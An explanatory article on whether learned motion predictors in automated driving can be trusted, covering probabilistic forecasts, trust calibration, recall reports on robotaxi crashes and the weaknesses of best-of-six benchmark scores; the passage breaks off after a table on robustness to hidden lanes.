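# Trust and trustworthiness of learned motion predictions in automated driving

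## What does a motion predictor do, and what would it mean to trust one?

Motion prediction in automated driving, also called trajectory prediction or motion forecasting, estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Human drivers do this all the time, mostly without noticing. A driver approaching a junction expects the car ahead to slow for a red light and the pedestrian at the kerb to wait. An automated vehicle needs some equivalent because it covers about 14 metres every second at 50 km/h, and a path that is clear now may not be clear when the vehicle gets there.

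A motion predictor is a model that learns from large collections of recorded traffic to forecast where road users will go. It takes their recent movement as input, and usually a map. Such models have overtaken the rules that engineers first wrote by hand for this task, as Yao (2026) recounts in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*.

### From sensors to steering

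*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages in the traditional design for automated driving: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the predictor forecasts what those objects will do. The planner uses the forecasts to choose the vehicle's path, and the control stage converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a fault to a stage. However, an error in one stage affects the stages after it. If perception misses a cyclist, the predictor can't forecast the cyclist's motion, so the planner won't slow down for the cyclist.

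The vehicle's plan also affects what it has to predict. If an automated vehicle edges forward, the driver waiting at the side road may decide to stay put. The "correct forecast" is therefore somewhat hard to define, since what the other driver does depends partly on what the vehicle does. Yao notes that strictly predicting first and planning second tends to produce overly cautious driving, and that researchers increasingly treat the two together.

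A rival design, end-to-end driving, trains one neural network to go from sensor data to a path or steering commands. The idea goes back at least to 1989, when a small network called ALVINN steered a vehicle from camera and laser images. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now build systems of this kind, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has adopted only part of this design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that engineers can train end to end, with a component that both predicts the motion of other road users and generates the vehicle's own path. A slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, lists "agent predictions" as a separate output from driving actions. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic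 law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the dispute remains open. Yao observes that competitive end-to-end systems usually keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task, so the two camps differ less on prediction than the dispute suggests. Engineers can compare the forecasts from these systems with what road users then did. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering must still anticipate other traffic, but it produces no forecast that engineers can check.

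### What goes in and what comes out

Public datasets show roughly what a predictor receives as input. Argoverse 2, which contains about 250,000 recorded traffic scenes, represents each road user as a track that gives its position, heading and velocity ten times a second, with a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Its maps show lane boundaries, crosswalks and which lanes lead into which. Waymo Open, another large dataset, adds the size of each road user and the state of the traffic lights. In these datasets, predictors receive 1 to 5 seconds of past movement. They forecast 3 seconds ahead in the first Argoverse dataset, 6 in Argoverse 2 and 8 in Waymo Open.

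A motion predictor usually outputs several possible paths for the same road user. Each distinct future is called a mode, and most predictors give it a probability. A car at a junction might have one mode for turning left, one for going straight on and one for waiting. The number of paths is partly a convention of the competitions that dataset owners run. *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Argoverse and Waymo score a predictor's six most likely paths, while nuScenes uses five or ten.

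Many predictors also put a spread around each path. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, describe one influential model, the Motion Transformer, which won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022 and served as the base for the winners of the next two years. For every mode and every moment it outputs a two-dimensional bell curve over positions on the road. The probability density for finding the road user at position *o* at time *t* is then a weighted sum:

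P(*o*, *t*) = *p*₁·N₁(*o*, *t*) + *p*₂·N₂(*o*, *t*) + … + *p*ₖ·Nₖ(*o*, *t*)

Here each N is the bell curve for one mode, and each *p* is that mode's probability. The formula separates uncertainty about which way the car will go (the *p*'s) from uncertainty about exactly where it will be if it goes that way (the widths of the curves).

Motion predictors need to consider several futures because a single best guess can be worse than useless at a fork, where the average of "left" and "right" is a path into the divider. The available data often leave the outcome uncertain. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that drivers do not share their intentions, and that a recorded track leaves out things a human would notice, such as a turn signal. Two situations can therefore look identical in the data and end differently.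 More data of the same type will not remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model has seen too few similar cases, and more of the right data would reduce it. The paper adds that rare cases are typically the unsafe ones, so a predictor is likely to have few examples of the situations where a mistake does the most harm.

The probabilities matter because the planner uses them to weight the predicted paths. In the system that Ullrich and colleagues studied, the planner tries out many candidate paths and adds up penalties for each, covering safety, progress, comfort and normal road behaviour. For every road user within 50 metres, it adds a penalty for coming close to each of that road user's predicted paths, multiplied by the confidence attached to that prediction. A prediction with near-zero confidence adds almost nothing to the total, so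 the planner practically ignores a dangerous path even if the predictor has drawn it perfectly.

### To brake or to continue

For example, suppose a car waits at a side road as an automated vehicle approaches on the main road. If the automated vehicle brakes, it always avoids a collision. If it continues and the car pulls out, they collide. In invented units, the delay and discomfort of braking are a harm of 1 and a collision is a harm of 1,000.

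If the chance that the car pulls out is *p*, continuing has an expected loss of 1,000 × *p*, and braking has a loss of 1 whatever the car does. The vehicle should therefore brake when 1,000 × *p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.001.

Now suppose the predictor puts the chance at 0.0005 when the truth is 0.03. The planner calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for continuing, which is less than 1, so it continues. The true expected cost is 30. Over 10,000 such encounters, the forecast implies 5 collisions, but about 300 would occur. Yet the predictor's most likely path, "the car stays where it is", is right about 9,700 times out of 10,000, so the predictor would look excellent to anyone who scored it on that path alone.

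A second predictor that puts the chance at 0.5 is numerically much further from the true value of 0.03, but it leads to the right decision because both numbers lie on the same side of the threshold. Overestimating a risk can also lead to the wrong decision. At a quiet junction where the true chance is 0.0001, a predictor that puts it at 0.002 makes the vehicle brake, incurring a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. On a real road the loss could be higher, since hard braking for no visible reason can cause a collision from behind, which the example assumes won't happen.

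So the quality of a forecast depends on the decision it informs. Common accuracy scores measure the distance between predicted and actual paths, not whether the forecast falls on the right side of the 0.001 threshold.

### Trustworthiness and trust

Was the first predictor trustworthy? As a guide to what usually happens, yes. As a basis for deciding whether to brake, plainly not. Trustworthiness is a property of the system: how far it does what people rely on it to do, in the conditions where they rely on it. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, whether or not the system deserves it. (Some researchers use "trustworthy" more broadly. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues start from European guidelines that also cover privacy, fairness and human oversight, though they then concentrate on evaluation, robustness and interpretability.)

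Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust an AI model to keep some particular commitment, which they call a contract, and that any discussion of trust has to state the contract. The predictor at the side road keeps the contract "identify the path the car will most probably take" but breaks the contract "put the chance of pulling out on the correct side of the braking threshold". If a team tests the first contract but relies on the second, its evidence, however good, doesn't support that reliance.

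*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how much trust is appropriate. It defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. For instance, a driver may trust a feature but not use it because it is too much trouble to switch on.

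On this account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Under-trust, which they call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Kraus and colleagues (2019) apply the scheme to cars in *The More You Know*, where a distrustful driver keeps hold of the wheel even when the automation would have driven more safely.

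Trust can be right on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Lee and See therefore also ask whether trust has *resolution*, meaning that it changes appreciably when capability changes, and *specificity*, meaning that it applies to particular functions and moments. If a predictor does well with cars on straight roads but badly with cyclists at roundabouts, a driver who always trusts it according to its average performance will trust it too much there.

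Jacovi and colleagues also propose a causal condition, under which trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness produces it. Trust should then change when trustworthiness does, so they propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust stays the same, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface. Comparing only the levels of trust and trustworthiness can miss this. For example, a passenger might relax because the screen shows a smooth animation of the surrounding traffic. If the car happens to drive well, her level of trust is right, but she would be just as relaxed if a software update made the car worse.

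"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Forecast probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The predictor at the side road is badly calibrated in this sense, because it gave a probability of 0.0005 to an event with a frequency of 0.03. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the predictor is. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. For example, a driver who has learned that the car misjudges side roads, and keeps a foot over the brake there, has well-calibrated trust in a predictor with badly calibrated probabilities.

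### Who has to trust a prediction, and for what

The engineer who releases software has to judge how often its forecasts will fail across many future encounters, how badly, and whether the rest of the system will cope when they do. Any single forecast matters little to that decision. Waymo writes that it deploys an improved version only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk. The engineer is mainly judging trustworthiness on other people's behalf, and Jacovi and colleagues would hesitate to call this trust, because by their definition a person who trusts must be exposed to the risk, and an expert who inspects a model may not be.

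A regulator does something similar with less access. Before approval, the regulator must decide whether the manufacturer's evidence supports putting the vehicle on the road, and Ullrich and colleagues note that the opacity of learned predictors makes approval harder. After a crash, an investigator needs to know what the system expected the other road user to do at a particular moment and why it acted on that forecast, which good average performance doesn't explain.

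A driver who may have to take over has seconds to decide, and often sees only the car's behaviour and perhaps a display, not the forecast itself. A passenger decides whether to get in. Passengers can go by their own past rides and by reputation, but otherwise they rely on what experts have concluded. Jacovi and colleagues call this reliance on experts trust "by proxy".

Whether the car has a driver depends on its level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the technology only supports a driver, who has to supervise it throughout. From Level 3, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 system may still return control to the driver, with some notice,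 when it malfunctions or leaves the conditions it was built for, but a Level 4 system never relies on a driver to take over.

In driver assistance, safety depends partly on the driver's trust. A driver who trusts the system too much stops watching, while one who trusts it too little overrides it when it was about to do the right thing. Level 3 keeps some of this dependence, mostly at the handover. In a driverless vehicle, the passenger's trust does not affect whether the car brakes. Distrust may put a passenger off riding again, but a complacent passenger can fall asleep without adding to the danger. People outside the vehicle are a partial exception, since a pedestrian who steps out expecting a driverless car to stop is relying heavily on its predictor.

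The same predictor could be used in both kinds of vehicle, but it would have to meet very different standards. Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", a remark that Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) interprets as aimed at Tesla. Whether or not Waymo is right, the side-road example shows why the step is large. If the predictor gives a forecast of 0.0005 that should have been 0.03, an attentive driver may still brake, though late, but in a car with no driver some other part of the system has to catch the error.

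## How have wrong predictions led to crashes?

Most of what the public knows about crashes that followed a wrong prediction comes from documents published by two US government agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some serious crashes and publishes long reports on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file when they find a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a formal notice about faulty software, which the company may have replaced weeks earlier, and rarely requires cars to go back to a workshop. The companies write the recall reports themselves, so a phrase like "exceptionally rare" is a company's description of its own failure.

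### Tempe, 2018: discarded history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The NTSB found that its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

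Uber's software predicted an object's path from its assigned goal and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the type of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally got the goal of driving along that lane, while an object of unknown type got no goal. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the tracking history, and without a history it often predicted that the object would stay where it was.

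The woman's classification changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
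| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast placed the pedestrian outside the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time. A few seconds of stored positions would have shown her sideways movement, but the system discarded them each time it classified her differently. When it kept a classification for a moment, it used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

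Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, even though its software lacked that goal. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The human operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber trained the operators for it.

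The wrong forecasts used up the time in which the car could easily have stopped. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 29 metres at the hardest braking Uber allowed, not counting the time the brakes take to build up. When the forecast finally put the woman fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had roughly 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop.

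The forecasts only partly explain the crash, because other safeguards also failed. Uber had delayed emergency braking by one second to prevent hard stops after false alarms, and had ruled out hard braking when it would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator, whose job was to take over, had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. According to BTW Media, the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

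Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It then replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. According to Uber, the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. However, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that this version also contained other changes. If it recognised her correctly from 4.5 seconds on, her label may hardly have changed after that, and the replay would then have barely tested the effect of keeping earlier positions.

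### Cruise, 2022 and 2023: a turn lane and a hidden bus

On 3 June 2022, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was coming towards it at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns only, where the limit was 25 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise vehicle predicted that the other car would turn right, directly into its path. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. Instead, the other car left the turn lane, went straight on and struck the Cruise vehicle on its right rear side.

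Cruise defended the prediction as reasonable, and the police found the other party most at fault. The other car's lane did suggest a right turn, but the car was going too fast to make one without first slowing sharply. Taking a corner with a 15-metre radius at 40 mph requires a sideways acceleration of more than 2 g, about twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver was also speeding in a bus lane, which was some evidence that lane markings were a poor guide to what they would do next.

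The Cruise vehicle braked, which would have been the right response if the other car had turned, but that car went straight and the Cruise vehicle was stopped in its path. Cruise disabled these left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars could drive. It released new software on 6 July and then gradually brought the turns back. The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

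The following March, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. As it pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, the car's sensors detected both sections, but then the rear section hid the front. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

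Automated cars should normally keep predicting the motion of something that has gone out of view. A system that dropped every cyclist who passed behind a van would be dangerous, and in Tempe the software discarded too much. At the bus stop, Cruise's software gave old information too much weight. The car was about to hit the rear of the bus, which was in plain view. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted motion of the front of the bus instead of the actual motion of the rear.

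Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, and it updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. As evidence that the problem was rare, Cruise cited over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But the fault was only ten weeks old, so the miles driven before that release are not evidence about it. Cruise's simulations, which are better evidence, indicated that a similar crash was extremely unlikely even in very similar conditions, because it depended on the exact positions of the vehicles, the car's speed and the moment when the bus slowed. A fault that causes a crash only in such specific conditions is also hard to find before release.

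### Waymo, 2023: two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road. It was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

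Waymo told the regulator that its software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, but did not specify what path it had predicted. In a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, it blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. A vehicle on its own wheels goes roughly where it points, and a properly towed one follows the truck in front, but this pickup did neither. A model that had learned these patterns from ordinary traffic would probably mispredict the pickup's motion, and training it on more ordinary traffic would not help. The uncertainty was mostly epistemic, because anyone who understood the arrangement could have predicted how the pickup would move. Ideally the software would have detected that the arrangement was unfamiliar, and the car would have kept its distance.

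The second collision is worrying beyond the damage it caused, because cars that run the same software can make the same mistake. To use invented numbers, if human drivers misjudged such a tow one time in ten, independently of each other, two drivers in a row would both hit the pickup one time in a hundred. If a fleet's software had a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge this kind of tow, both cars would share the flaw, and both would hit the pickup about one time in ten. The average number of collisions would be the same, but the fleet's would come in clusters.

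The same thing can happen with faults unrelated to prediction. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Shared software makes repairs faster. Cruise argued that this is one of the great benefits of automated vehicles, because a whole fleet can improve at once, whereas human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes. Waymo began installing its update on 20 December and had it in all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January. Until each car received the update, it could presumably have made the same error with another badly towed vehicle.

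### Zoox, 2025: an overconfident forecast

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, which Amazon owns, was driving in Las Vegas when a car edged towards its lane from a driveway. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the car would continue forward. Instead, the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributed the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that can occur at speeds above 40 mph.

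A forecast's confidence is important because no model can always predict whether a car creeping out of a driveway will go or stop. If the forecast gives both outcomes a substantial probability, the planner has a reason to choose a path that is safe in either case.

The invented penalties from the side-road example also apply here, 1 for braking and 1,000 for a collision. In this example, early braking avoids a collision whatever the car does, while steering right has no penalty if the car pulls out but causes a collision if it stops. Steering is therefore better only if the chance of a stop is below 0.001, the same threshold as before. The planner steers if the forecast chance of a stop is 0.0005 and brakes if it is 0.2.

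Zoox's software gave too much probability to a car pulling out, the opposite of the predictor's mistake in the side-road example. This exaggerated the danger, but it was still unsafe because the robotaxi steered right as well as slowing, and steering right only made sense if the car was going to move out of the way.

Zoox does not explain why the problem was limited to speeds above 40 mph. A likely reason is that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car needs more than three times as much distance to stop from 45 mph as from 25 mph, so a slower robotaxi may have had room to stop after the forecast was wrong.

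### Braking for a danger that isn't there

A wrong prediction can also cause someone else to run into the automated vehicle. Cruise recalled the software of all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet in August 2024 because they sometimes braked unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist came up quickly from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: wrong prediction of the follower's path, reduced sensor precision at close range, and mistaken responses to something ahead.

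NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the agency's investigation, lists 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed, four of which involved injuries. Investigators selected the braking events by measures such as deceleration and did not judge whether the braking was appropriate, so the events were not necessarily errors. Cruise (2024) disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed the recall to settle the matter. It also identified eight collisions that might be related.

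In April 2024, a motorcycle weaving between lanes in San Francisco hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind. Zoox (2025) wrote that the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked harder than necessary. When NHTSA (2025) closed its inquiry into Zoox's braking, it attributed four collisions, three of them involving injuries, in part to the company's vehicles.

Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was meant to prevent needless braking, but suppressing needless braking will sometimes suppress a necessary stop too. Making the software quicker to brake tends to cause more needless stops. Better forecasts can reduce both errors, but changing only the threshold for braking usually reduces one and increases the other.

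### How companies find and fix the faults

Zoox published the clearest timeline. It paused all driverless operations after the crash on 8 April. Two days later it had established, "with simulation and analysis", that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, and it resumed service where speeds stayed below that. On 11 April it confirmed the root cause and started to test an update in simulation and on cars with a human driver. The update passed internal safety clearance on 15 April, and all Zoox vehicles on public roads had it by 17 April.

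Zoox and Cruise both restricted where or how their cars could drive while they looked for a remedy, which is sensible because it reduces the risk before anyone fully understands the fault. But the public has to take the quality of the repairs largely on trust. Zoox does not describe what its safety clearance involves or how many scenes it simulated. Cruise reported after both crashes that the failure would not recur, but did not publish the tests behind that conclusion. Replaying the original crash is a fairly weak test, because engineers already know the answer. It is more useful to vary the speeds, positions and timing, as Cruise did when it investigated the bus crash, and to check that the update has not made something else worse, since a routine update introduced the bus fault.

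Most recent recalls concern other problems. Waymo's 2026 recalls include those over flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and the freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two more, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, which apparently cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. NHTSA is also investigating whether Waymo's earlier fix to keep its vehicles from passing stopped school buses worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Zoox's July 2026 recall concerned heavy smoke (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

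The most similar recent case to the Zoox driveway crash is a recall of 223 supervised test vehicles by Avride, another developer of automated cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride wrote that its system could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", such as moving into the next lane without yielding. These maneuvers may involve wrong predictions of how a car in the next lane will move, but Avride does not mention prediction.

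### Were the predictors learned, and how often were they right?

None of the five recall or investigation reports establishes that the component at fault was a learned model. The companies refer to "the ADS" (automated driving system) or to "software", which could be a trained network, hand-written rules or a mixture. The NTSB mentions machine learning only as a general feature of developing such systems. In Tempe, the failure seems to have come from explicit design decisions to discard an object's history when its label changed and to assign no goal to unknown objects. Engineers can find and rewrite such rules, but if a trained network had learned a similar weakness from its data, they might see the bad forecasts without finding any single instruction that produced them. The crashes are therefore good evidence of how prediction can fail in traffic, but they can't show whether learned predictors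 are more or less dangerous than the rules they replaced.

The five reports also don't show how often predictions succeed. Only Cruise's, from 2022, gives a count of comparable manoeuvres alongside a failure, with one such incident in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. A single event is very little to estimate a rate from. If the turns were independent and equally risky, the usual 95% interval would run from about one incident in 5 million turns to one in 22,000. Few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a bus lane, so the figure also gives little idea of how the software would handle another one.

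The number of recalls depends partly on negotiation. Cruise filed its 2022 report after NHTSA suggested that a recall notice was the proper way to inform the public, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). Cruise also counted crashes rather than wrong forecasts. If the speeding car had arrived a few seconds later, the same mistaken forecast might have led only to a sudden stop, and the public would probably never have heard of it.

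## Do good benchmark scores show that a predictor can be relied on?

Developers usually test a new predictor on a benchmark before trying it on public roads. A benchmark, such as Argoverse, nuScenes or Waymo Open, is a collection of recorded traffic scenes with rules for scoring. A program measures how far the predicted paths are from the path the road user took. The recordings come from real traffic and any team can enter, so outsiders can compare predictors, which they can't do with the private tests behind a recall.

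### How the scores work

The basic measurement is displacement, the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position at the same moment. Its average over the whole path is the average displacement error (ADE), and its value at the last moment is the final displacement error (FDE). Since predictors output several paths, benchmarks usually score only the best one. For K paths over T moments:

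minADE = min over *k* of (1/T) · Σₜ ‖*y*ₖ(*t*) − *y*(*t*)‖

minFDE = min over *k* of ‖*y*ₖ(T) − *y*(T)‖

Here *y*ₖ(*t*) is the position on path *k* at moment *t*, and *y*(*t*) is where the road user really was.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one. Argoverse counts a miss when none of the paths ends within 2 metres of the true endpoint, while nuScenes counts one when none stays within 2 metres of the true path at every point. Waymo sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel. Brier-minFDE equals minFDE + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the best path, so it penalises low confidence in that path. The overlap rate measures how often a road user's most probable predicted path would run into another road user.

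The benchmarks also rank predictors by different scores. According to Carrasco Limeros and colleagues, nuScenes uses minADE over five paths and Argoverse uses brier-minFDE over six. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* ranks by "Soft mAP", averaged over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, with the miss rate as a secondary measure. Soft mAP groups cases by manoeuvre, so rare left turns count as much as common straight driving. A miss made with high confidence lowers the score.

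### The best of six

Scoring only the best of the six paths is reasonable because, when a car could turn left or right, a predictor that offers both should not be penalised for the turn the driver didn't make. But the automated vehicle has to act before anyone knows which path will be best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor outputs six possible endpoints for a car. One lies 0.5 m from where the car ends up and has a probability of 0.02. The other five lie 8 m away and share the remaining 0.98. The minFDE is an excellent 0.5 m and the miss rate is zero, but the probability-weighted error is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.85 m. A planner that weights predictions by their probability would plan almost entirely around the five wrong ones.

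Brier-minFDE partly accounts for this by adding a penalty, which raises the score to 0.5 + 0.98² = 1.46. But the penalty can never exceed 1, however wrong the probabilities are. A second predictor that gives a probability of 0.98 to a path ending 1.6 m from the truth scores 1.60, so it would rank below the first, though nearly any planner would do better with it.

The penalty is even weaker for rare events. The side-road predictor gave a probability of 0.0005 to an event whose true chance was 0.03. Its average penalty differs from that of a predictor that draws identical paths but gets the probability right by (0.03 − 0.0005)², or about 0.0009. On a leaderboard in metres, that is less than a millimetre, even though the error in probability decides whether the vehicle brakes. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, report that less than 15 cm separated the top 100 entries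 on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, or roughly 1.5 mm from one entry to the next on average, and that 8 cm separated the top 20 on Waymo's.

The best-of-six rule makes recent predictors look more accurate than their most probable paths are. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026) scored QCNet, DeMo and Polaris on 24,984 road users from the Argoverse 2 test set. Under the best-of-six rule, the average displacement error plus the probability penalty was between 1.25 and 1.32. When only the most probable path counted, it rose to between 2.07 and 2.19. The endpoint score for that single path was 4.4 to 4.7. At most 1 of this is the penalty, so the most probable path ended at least 3.4 m from the truth on average. QCNet had the lowest average error for the single path but the highest endpoint error, so the ranking of the three predictors depends on which score is used.

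Displacement errors don't distinguish between errors along the direction of travel and errors to the side. At 50 km/h a car covers more than 80 m in the six seconds of the forecast, so an error of 3.4 m forward or backward often won't matter much, but the same error sideways puts the car in another lane.

In 2026, Wizwand's *Motion forecasting*, a page that collects published results, lists DeMo as the best predictor on the Argoverse 2 test set, though such pages can lag behind the official leaderboards. DeMo's miss rate is 12%, which means that in about one case in eight, none of its six predicted paths ended within 2 m of the actual endpoint. The competition has also shaped how researchers design predictors. Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) argue in *Recall to Predict* that heavy optimisation for endpoint scores such as minFDE has made predictors less interpretable.

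### Judging the other five paths

A best-of-six score assesses only the most accurate of six predicted paths. Carrasco Limeros et al. (2024) proposed a framework for trustworthy evaluation that assesses the whole output for accuracy, diversity and admissibility.

Diversity is the degree to which the paths represent different futures. Researchers can measure it by the number of lanes the paths reach or by the spread of final headings and speeds. Diversity alone is a poor guide to a predictor's quality, because bad paths are often diverse. One common measure divides the average endpoint error by the smallest one, so making useless paths worse can improve a predictor's score. This is partly why the framework examines the three properties together.

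Admissibility concerns whether the predicted paths stay on the road, avoid other road users and respect traffic rules. The overlap rate is one measure of it. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues knew of no existing measure of compliance with traffic rules, so they introduced one, the share of paths that run against the direction of traffic.

DenseTNT had ranked at the top of the Argoverse benchmark, yet when it predicted 12 paths for each road user, about 7% of the paths ran against traffic. A check for leaving the road would have missed most of these wrong-way paths, because 97% of all paths stayed within the drivable area. Adding a layer that groups the paths by intention removed the wrong-way ones, but this result was guaranteed because the layer discards any path that differs from the lane's direction by more than 45 degrees.

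It is hard to tell how much harm these paths would do if a vehicle used them. DenseTNT attached no probabilities to its paths, so the 7% is the share of predicted paths that go the wrong way, not a forecast that 7% of drivers will. A planner that responded to every path would probably brake for cars that were not coming.

A predictor should sometimes forecast traffic violations, because people sometimes commit them. The woman in Tempe crossed away from a crosswalk, and the driver in Cruise's 2022 crash went straight on from a turn lane. A predictor that offered only lawful paths would score perfectly on this kind of admissibility but would have been wrong both times. A better test would compare how often the predictor forecasts a violation with how often people commit one.

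The framework doesn't combine its measures into a single number. It leaves whoever knows what the system is for to decide how to weigh them. This is sensible but awkward for a leaderboard, which requires a single ranking.

### What happens when part of the scene disappears

Benchmarks also give the predictor clean input, but a real perception system misses things. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues therefore hid random parts of the scene from two predictors, PGP on nuScenes and DenseTNT on Argoverse. They did not hide the past movement of the road user whose path the model had to predict.

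| Hidden from the predictor | PGP, minADE of five paths (m) | DenseTNT, minADE of twelve paths (m) | DenseTNT, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.30 | 0.763 | 4.3% |
| 5% of lanes | 1.36 | 0.777 | 4.9% |
| 10% of lanes | 1.41 | 0.799 | 5.9% |
| 20% of lanes | 1.54 | 0.858 | 8.4% |
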